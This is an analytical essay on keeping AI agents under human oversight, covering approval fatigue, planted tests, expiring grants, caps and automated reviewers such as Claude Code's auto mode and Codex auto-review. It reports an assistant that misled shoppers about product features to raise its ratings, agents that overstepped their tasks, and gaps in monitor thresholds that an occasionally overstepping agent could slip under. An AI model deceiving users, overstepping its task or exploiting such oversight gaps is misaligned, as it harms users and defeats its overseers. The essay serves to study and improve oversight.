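Developers can also train an assistant on judgments that people make once they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the observation that someone who rates advice on the spot is really rating a prediction. The value they report is

average of *U*(*s*), with *s* drawn from what the user believes will happen

where *s* is a possible outcome and *U*(*s*) is its worth to the user. The assistant's words affect those beliefs, so training on the ratings rewards it for raising expectations. Liang and colleagues replace the user's beliefs with a simulation:

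average of *U*(*s*), with *s* drawn from a separate model's prediction

The predicting model doesn't see the conversation. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve its score by talking the outcome up.

Their main test was a shopping assistant. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking the assistant. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. As the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers became steadily more satisfied while the real value of their choices fell. In one example, this assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the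 three had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two trained assistants. Each person rated the assistant immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
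| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate satisfaction ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared the assistants on those alone would have seen no reason to prefer the better one.

This is strong evidence that delayed feedback can correct a misleading signal, at least where the outcome is clear. The participants had assigned requirements and weren't spending their own money, and a single fact showed whether they had chosen well. The training feedback came from a language model standing in for people. Liang and colleagues note that when consequences unfold over several stages, the simulations may need to adapt as events develop.

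With the architect's emails, for example, a simulation that leaves out her office's schedule would predict a pleased client and give the earlier delivery date a good score. Waiting for the real outcome would avoid this error but could take weeks. Even then, hindsight corrects her beliefs about what happened, but not any standards the assistant has lowered.

### Planted test actions

A *planted test action* is a harmless, deliberately wrong request inserted to check whether the reviewer notices it. The architect's assistant might ask to send a confidential drawing to the wrong client, with software that blocks the transfer if she approves. Because the right answer is known, each test measures her attention directly.

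Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray machines add stored images of weapons and other prohibited items to pictures of real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a test. The tests also make threats appear more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare things. Planted requests could do the same for the architect by reminding her that "no" is sometimes the right answer.

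Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) evaluated this measure in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's test score predicted whether they would catch real prohibited items that undercover testers tried to smuggle through. This matters because an earlier study they cite had found such a link in one data set but not in another.

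One person's score becomes dependable only after many tests. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It took about 100 tests per screener to reach 0.7, the usual minimum, and they recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. Reliability rose with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

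*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 tests. A score based on 20 tests would have a reliability of 0.32, so about two thirds of the variation in such scores would be noise.

Suppose the architect catches 3 of 20 planted requests. Her estimated catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, so her reflex rate could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Estimating it to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 200 tests. If 2.9% of her requests were tests, as at the airport, and she answered 20 requests a day, she would see 20 tests in seven working weeks but would need well over a year to see 200, and her habits could change several times in that period.

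A company with many users can measure their average result precisely by giving each user a few tests. It could then use that average as its starting estimate for each new user and adjust the estimate slowly as that user's results come in. This works less well for users who differ greatly from the average, and those users matter most if an assistant has learned to target people who don't check.

The tests also have to resemble real mistakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners rated 34% of the test images as having visual artifacts, showing an unrealistic situation, or both. A user who learns to recognise fake requests will score well without checking the real ones any better. Fakes that are too obvious have the same effect. Very subtle ones may take up the user's time and teach her to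 distrust a good assistant.

Planted requests involve deceiving the user, so she should agree to them in advance. The airport screeners knew that test images monitored their performance. Telling the user about the tests may make her more careful, in which case they measure how attentive she is when she knows she is being tested. If the tests continue, her extra care may be a benefit.

### Plans instead of steps

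Another approach is to ask users to approve a plan. The architect might approve "answer this week's meeting requests, and leave delivery dates to me" once, instead of judging forty emails. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they at least sometimes disagree when asked to approve a plan.

But an approved plan is evidence about the assistant's later actions only if the assistant follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different from what they expected. A program could compare the log with the plan and prompt the user for approval again when the two differ. This comparison is easy for a rule such as "no delivery dates" but hard for an instruction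 such as "keep the client happy".

A clearer account of the agent's work doesn't necessarily improve the review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they had a long list of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't noticeably more accurate. This is worrying for anyone checking whether users endorse a result, because a quick and confident approval looks the same whether or not the person has found the mistake.

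Users who approve a plan can still check the work before it is finished. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent complete one logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. That way, the architect could see a day's replies side by side and notice that three of them promise the same afternoon, which she couldn't tell from any single reply.

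### Prompts that make people think first

Designers can also interrupt reflexive approval with *cognitive forcing*, a design that pushes people to think about a decision before they accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

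Some participants saw the AI's advice and its explanation at once. Others either had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to request it. When the AI was wrong, people in these forcing conditions picked the wrong ingredient it had suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice at once. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. Forcing thus undid part of the damage from bad advice, but people who had no AI still did better, finding the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases.

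In this experiment, the forcing designs reduced errors when the AI was wrong, but they did not improve accuracy across all meals compared with showing the advice immediately. Designers therefore have the most reason to use them where wrong advice does much more harm than right advice does good.

Participants rated their wish to use the forcing designs at 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for the simpler designs, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But they found the forcing designs more complex, and the better people did when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to like or trust the system. A company that chose designs by user satisfaction could easily discard the ones that protected people best.

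The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

The assistant could ask the architect which delivery date she expects before it shows her the draft. If she answers "21 March" and the draft offers 14 March, software can point out the conflict even if she skims the email. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking high-stakes questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Participants in the experiment saw each design for only 13 meals, so the results don't show whether the effect would last over months of use. A 30-second wait on each of forty emails a day would add up to twenty minutes, and the architect would have good reason to switch it off or allow everything permanently.

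### How many requests to send

Each of these checks uses some of the architect's attention, as does every ordinary prompt. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if a reviewer tires as requests accumulate. A language model and a set of fixed rules gave each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after *ℓ* requests is

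max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, then loses 2 percentage points with each one, and from the 65th onwards catches only 20%.

A dangerous action can get through because the software allows it or because the reviewer misses it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of failure but eventually increases the second.

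| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A calculation shows why the safest share is below 100%. Suppose the reviewer currently catches 60% of dangerous actions and will see ten more of them while still getting more tired. One extra request lowers the chance of catching each of the ten by 0.02, so the reviewer misses 0.2 more dangerous actions on average. If the extra request is dangerous with probability *q*, reviewing it catches 0.6*q* dangerous actions on average. Sending it makes the system safer only if 0.6*q* is more than 0.2, which means *q* must be above one third.

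The peak follows entirely from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed constant, even at a low level, sending more dangerous actions for review could only reduce the danger that got through. Nobody has fitted the curve to people who review an agent's actions. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but they caught about 17% at the start, while Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100%.

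The percentages shouldn't guide the settings of a real assistant either. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, so it makes sense to send about two thirds of them for review. An email assistant whose proposals are nearly all harmless might do best to send very few. Turan also labelled the cases alone, and the labels are open to dispute, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions.

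The simulation still suggests that a planted test or a forced question might catch one bad email but tire the architect enough that she misses another.

### Giving weak approvals less weight

Planted tests and later reviews also show which approvals deserve trust. The assistant could then adjust what it learns from each click based on how likely that kind of click is to catch a mistake. The table only illustrates the method, because its catch rates come from experiments described earlier, which involved different people and tasks. It assumes that Yan's participants refuse 6% of good actions and Anthropic's testers 1%.

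| Approval | Bad actions caught | Odds of endorsement multiplied by | Approvals needed to equal one in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly worded request, as in Yan's experiment | 60% | 2.3 | 1 |
| A prompt early in a session, as for Anthropic's testers | 17% | 1.19 | about 5 |
| A prompt after 50 or more others | 5% | 1.04 | about 20 |
| A click too fast for any reading | 0% | 1 | no number is enough |

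An approval can come too quickly to mean much. A 150-word email takes over half a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so the architect can't have read it if she approves it after two seconds. Similarly, if she selects twenty drafts and clicks "send all" after opening three, the assistant should count three approvals at most.

A slow approval is harder to interpret, because the user may have been on the phone. Some quick approvals are also sound, since the user might recognise a routine reply at a glance. Developers would do better to group approvals by speed, time of day and position in the session, and use planted tests to measure how often users catch mistakes in each group. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether users still ask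 for more information when the stakes are higher.

Even a detailed record of attention can't show that someone understood. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' gaze, physiological signals and on-screen actions. Some programmers who missed an error had run only generic checks or hadn't produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and others had seen evidence of the error but misread it. The architect might likewise read every word of an email without comparing the date with her schedule.

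Discounting reduces what an assistant can gain by asking its user for approval when she is tired, since those approvals count for little. But if slow approvals count for more, training could then favour longer and more confusing emails because she takes longer to approve them.

Applying such a discount requires recording how quickly a person works, when she tires and what she misses. Mitchell and colleagues call this workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. This already happens to airport screeners. The European Union requires extra training for those whose test scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. An office worker who knew her manager could see review times might leave each prompt open for a minute before clicking, which would ruin the measure.

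The architect has no manager, but her assistant's maker would still hold a record of when she stops reading requests before approving them. It could store the record on her computer, show it only to her and delete it after a few weeks. It should also keep the record away from the part of the assistant that decides what to ask and when. If the assistant were still rewarded for every acceptance, it could use the record to send its most doubtful requests at the hour when she no longer checks them.

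## Limiting what can be granted, and for how long

Planted tests, forced questions and later reviews all take some of the architect's attention. A limit on what she can grant, or on how long a grant lasts, still works when she is busy designing a building.

### Grants that expire

In the two-state model, 2% of users without a certain grant gave it in each session, 0.2% of holders withdrew it, and 91% eventually held it. Suppose each grant also expires after 50 sessions on average, so that another 2% of grants end in each session. If *x* is the expiry rate, the long-run share becomes

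*g* / (*g* + *r* + *x*)

which is 0.02/0.042, or about 48%. Nobody has to notice a mistake or find a setting for this to happen.

That figure assumes that the grant simply lapses. If the assistant asks whether to renew it, and users renew a share *m* of expiring grants on the spot, the long-run share is

*g* / (*g* + *r* + *x*(1 − *m*))

If everyone clicks "renew", the share goes back to 91% and the expiry date has only added another prompt. A renewal question is useful if people refuse the grants they no longer want and keep the others. The table compares these two kinds of grant, using refusal rates from the experiments by Yan and Anthropic and the 1% assumed earlier. Those rates describe single actions, so they only illustrate what might happen with renewals.

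| What happens at expiry | Share holding an unwanted grant | Share holding a wanted grant |
|---|---|---|
| The grant never expires | 91% | 91% |
| It lapses without a question | 48% | 48% |
| Users refuse to renew 60% of unwanted grants and 6% of wanted ones | 59% | 86% |
| Users refuse to renew 13.6% of unwanted grants and 1% of wanted ones | 81% | 90% |

Attentive users are better off with the question, because they keep most of the grants they want. With inattentive users, silent lapse removes far more unwanted grants, but it removes wanted ones just as often. At a grant rate of 2%, a user who loses a useful grant sees prompts for another 50 sessions, on average, before granting it again. The returning prompts may also push people to grant sooner, and doubling the grant rate to 4% raises the long-run share with silent lapse from 48% to 65%.

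Android, Google's phone system, uses silent lapse on a large scale. Since Android 11, released in 2020, it has taken back sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. If the user opens the app again, the app has to ask for them again. Disuse is a convenient trigger because hardly anyone misses the permission. A rule based on disuse would end a grant the architect gave for one project and forgot, but it would never end her assistant's permission to send email, which the assistant uses every day. A grant that stays in use while her circumstances change needs to end on a fixed date or at an event such as the release of a new version of the assistant.

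Periodic reviews of employees' access also cover active grants, but they depend on the manager's answers. If a busy manager doesn't answer, the software either keeps the access, so the review changes nothing, or removes it, which can lock the finance team out of payroll.

The nearest experimental evidence on careless renewal comes from the third group in Yan's study, who set standing rules before the simulated day. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision much as an expiry date does. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the assistant asked them about (66.8%). This group approved each of the seven overreaching actions at a higher rate than the other two groups did. Yan warns that the groups aren't cleanly comparable, because people in this group saw a request only if their own rule had sent it to them. Still, people who put off a decision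 often say yes later, so they may also say yes when asked to renew a grant.

A grant can also end with the task it was for. OAuth, the common standard for letting an app into an online account, often gives access indefinitely. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes authority that covers only one task, and tests it on 100 user tasks and 634 calls that go beyond them. A call outside the task brings up a permission dialog. Limiting authority this way leaves the user less to withdraw later, but the dialog still depends on her reading it. Codex has an even narrower grant. If its automated reviewer blocks an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the approval doesn't cover similar ones, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*.

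### Withdrawal beside the actions it would stop

Expiry ends good and bad grants alike, but if grants are easier to withdraw, users can end one because of how the assistant has behaved. For example, each email the assistant sends by itself could appear in a list with the line "sent under the permission you gave in March" and a button that ends that permission. The architect would no longer have to connect a bad email with a forgotten grant and then search for the setting.

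Suppose the list doubles the share of unwanted actions that users notice, from 20% to 40%, and the button leads them to withdraw the grant after 60% of the ones they notice, up from 20%. If the assistant still does something unwanted in 5% of sessions, the withdrawal rate is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.2%, and the long-run share of users holding the grant falls from 91% to 63%. If an update doubles the rate of unwanted actions, the share falls further, to 45%, compared with 83% under the old rates. The improved percentages are guesses, but they show why a developer might value easy withdrawal even if few people use it, because the number of grants then depends more on how well the assistant behaves.

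In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of those who answered the permission questions wanted persistent information or audit logs. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find, which supports sending users a short periodic summary. For example, a monthly message could tell the architect how many emails were sent under each grant and show the five that committed the most money or time. A program should compile the message from the log, because the assistant would have a reason to leave out its own failures.

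The button also has to end the agent's authority when it is pressed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's queries must succeed before minute 45 and a query at minute 50 must fail because its authority has ended. The test also covers a query already under way at the moment of withdrawal, which for the architect would be a reply waiting in the outbox. A system could pass every test of withdrawal by refusing everything. The *false denial rate*, the share of legitimate actions that a system blocks, would reveal this, but the paper notes that studies almost always omit it.

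### Caps that approvals can't raise

Some actions can do so much damage that no record of harmless approvals should let an assistant take them unasked. Suppose a good action of a certain kind benefits the architect by 1 unit and a bad one harms her by 1,000. By Horvitz's rule, the assistant should act unasked only if it is more than 99.9% sure. If it starts at 95%, its odds have to grow about 53-fold. If the assistant assumes she has the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers and treats each approval as independent evidence, 30 approvals are enough. But if she doesn't read prompts, all the approvals she will ever give can multiply the odds by at most 1.16, which brings the assistant to 95.7%. Thirty approvals would therefore unlock the action because of an assumption about her that the approvals can't confirm. Under a fixed cap, approvals have no effect on whether the assistant may take the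 action unasked.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each. Hundreds of clean restarts of a service don't show that the agent can safely replace passwords, and for some classes a person has to authorise every action however good the record is. The paper mentions a practitioner's proposal to promote a class once people approve about 95% of proposals without changes, but points out that no measurement supports that number. Whether a class reaches the threshold can also depend on whether rejections are counted. Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, of which the user approves 90 unchanged, edits 4 and rejects 6. The approval rate is 90%, but leaving out the rejections raises it to 90/94, or 95.7%, which is enough for promotion. The paper also treats a rise in unchanged approvals as a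 reason against promotion if rollbacks rise as well. In the architect's office, the equivalent of a rollback is an email apologising for having given someone the wrong date.

Working products already have such caps. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, an agent must ask before it submits a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing to most places outside the user's project folders, because a file there could change the agent's own permissions and so remove the cap. However, the highest of the three autonomy levels, "autopilot", removes these confirmations, so the cap applies only until the user switches to that level.

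A cap that only forces a question protects a careful user much more than someone who approves 86% of dangerous commands. Other caps don't depend on the user's answer. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode has a category of *hard denies*, actions such as sending secrets to an outside address, which the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Similarly, the architect's assistant could leave the delivery date blank in every draft so that she has to type it. A spending limit also works when the user doesn't read the requests, provided it covers the total. A limit of $20 per purchase would have allowed the $12 travel insurance that the assistant in Yan's experiment tried to buy, and would allow it again on every trip.

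Some users set limits themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which collects accounts from Anthropic's customers, describes a manager at Garner Health who has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro block recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. But most people may not bother to set such limits. In Yan's experiment, only 16 of the 140 rules were "never". The day's tasks didn't require reading private data, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful. Yet only 10 of 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask".

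Participants couldn't know that in advance, and in the other three categories a "never" would have blocked necessary actions as well. A "never" on spending money, for example, would block booking the ride to the airport along with buying a lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules, based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, and, for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Delaying every email by an hour would give the architect time to stop a wrong one, but only if she looks at the outbox.

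### One objection against many approvals

The earlier arithmetic suggested that an assistant should reduce its initiative quickly after an objection and extend it slowly after approvals. A simple way to do this is to keep a running score for each kind of action, add 1 for an approval, subtract *k* for an objection, and give the assistant more freedom as the score grows. The score rises on average if fewer than one in *k* + 1 responses is an objection.

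With *k* at 1, the score rises until the user objects to half of all actions. A user who catches 13.6% of unwanted actions will never object that often, even if every action is unwanted, so the assistant's freedom grows without limit. With *k* at 19, the score stops rising when the user objects to 5% of actions. If the user catches 13.6% of unwanted actions and refuses 1% of wanted ones, that happens when about 32% of actions are unwanted. To stop the rise when 5% are unwanted, one objection would have to cancel about 60 approvals.

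The drawback is needless asking. In one variant, after any objection, the assistant asks about every action of that kind until it has received *k* approvals in a row. If every action is welcome but the user objects to 1% of them because the moment is wrong, the assistant would ask about 17% of its actions with *k* at 19, and about 45% with *k* at 60. All of those prompts would concern good actions, and people learn to stop reading prompts when that happens.

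Better labels reduce how often the assistant has to ask. If a "not now" button took the place of most accidental objections and left 0.2%, the assistant with *k* at 60 would ask about 11% of its actions. Salerno and colleagues' proposal to separate rejecting one action from rejecting an approach would also help, because the assistant would go back to asking about everything only when the user had objected to the kind of action.

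### A second model in place of the click

The other response to careless approvals is to remove the user's approval step. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's engineering account, the classifier never checks file reads and searches, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. It does check shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't use that commentary to argue for approval. It checks for four groups of danger: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other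 people's work.

A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first one flagged. The second check cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raises the miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could be from about 8% to 30%.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, including those for a package manager's scripts, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Rules for a single harmless tool, such as a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules can't be complete.

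OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and it must ask before going beyond those limits. A separate agent now answers these requests, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

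The automated reviewer approves 99% of requests, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of theirs. An approval rate can't show whether a reviewer, human or automated, is careful, so Trębacz and colleagues tested the automated one on artificial cases of excessive initiative. It refused 90.3% of them. The researchers also report that people and programs trying to break the system found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't present it as a guarantee.

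Codex interrupts its agent after three consecutive refusals, or ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. Any other result resets the consecutive count. An agent that was refused on every sixth request would stay under both limits, with at most nine refusals in any 50 reviews. The limits are good at stopping an agent that keeps trying to get past one obstacle, but weaker against one that oversteps occasionally.

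### Flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would then have contained serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would look worse. The ranking reverses in this way whenever the flagging rate in auto mode is more than about 2.6 times the manual rate. This is plausible because Claude works much longer between interruptions in auto mode and so has more chances to do something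 that gets flagged. But longer sessions also contain more actions, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode even more.

The grading could also favour auto mode. If the model that graded the sessions shares the classifier's tendency to mistake something the user said for consent, it will record some harms as requested, and the 2.4% will exclude them. People could check this by grading a sample without knowing the mode. Anthropic doesn't report such a check, or the number of sessions in each group. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but these problems, and the possibility that manual users had riskier work, make it a poor basis for saying how much safer auto mode is.

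Outside tests have produced less favorable results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions within two weeks of its preview. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports the result as a miss rate of up to 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Ambiguous instructions are the hardest case for a reviewer that must infer what the user wanted, so this figure and the 11% missed in the study of 1,053 testers can both be right. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks, and after the repairs that followed, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

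On his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirmations and that auto mode is better than constant clicking, but he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a software package whose test instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For users who find that too many routine actions go to review, OpenAI's documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox and avoiding broad rules that erase the boundary.

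### Harmless actions that nobody wanted

Most of these safeguards are designed to catch dangerous actions, but much of the initiative users don't want isn't dangerous. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another found that an agent had added extra files and rewritten the introduction to the code. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, so it probably wouldn't have stopped the extra files. Codex doesn't send actions inside the sandbox to its reviewer.

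Anthropic tells its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But the classifier checks an action against its list of dangers before it evaluates the user's intent. An email accepting an earlier delivery date doesn't delete or leak anything, so a classifier with no rule about delivery dates is unlikely to block it.

A reviewer can catch small oversteps if it checks whether the task calls for each action. In Yan's experiment, the model that screened actions for one group was given the assigned task. It asked the user about all seven overreaching actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. Blocking these actions would have stopped every overstep, but also more than a quarter of the necessary actions. The model instead left the decision to users, and half of the 44 participants in that group bought the $12 travel insurance. The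 model judged each action only once, so catching all seven oversteps doesn't establish how reliable such a reviewer would be.

Blocking suits dangerous commands, because a wrongly blocked command usually just means the assistant has to find another way. For harmless oversteps, blocking is often too severe, and users often approve too easily when asked. It may be better to list these oversteps in the monthly summary, with a button to undo the action and end the grant.

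### A default as a grant

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic scheduled the same change in most of its Claude apps for the last week of October. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *permission modes*, now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Organisations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

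OpenAI calls its automated reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is right in the sense that the sandbox limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Whether a user gains or loses protection depends on what she did before. If she had switched off every prompt, the automated reviewer reduces the agent's autonomy. But if she used to read each request, actions that needed her consent now run without it, which in practice amounts to a standing grant that she may never have given.

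Auto mode changes the judge, and according to Anthropic it also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the agent makes more of the open choices itself.

Claude Code shows a notice the first time the default starts a session in auto mode. It keeps any other default the user has saved, though on most individual and team plans it asks once whether to change it. Users can switch a running session to manual with one keystroke, but the next session starts in auto mode again unless they change a settings file. An expiry date is meant to make a grant of autonomy lapse, but here the user's withdrawal of the grant lapses instead.

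Notices also don't reach everyone. In a forum post titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex user who had seen the reviewer in a usage report asked what it does and whether it can be disabled. One post doesn't show how common this is. In companies, the user may not be the one who decides. Garner Health's administrators set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees.

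The default may still be right. If most people would approve nearly everything anyway, a reviewer that blocks 89% of clearly dangerous commands may protect them better than manual approval, and many would endorse the change if someone explained it. But a vendor can't infer that endorsement from how many people stay in auto mode, because staying takes no action. To find out, it could randomly assign consenting new users to one of the two modes, then show them a record of what their agent did after a month and ask which mode they want to keep. If most people in each group kept the mode they had been given, their choices would reflect the assignment more than their preferences.
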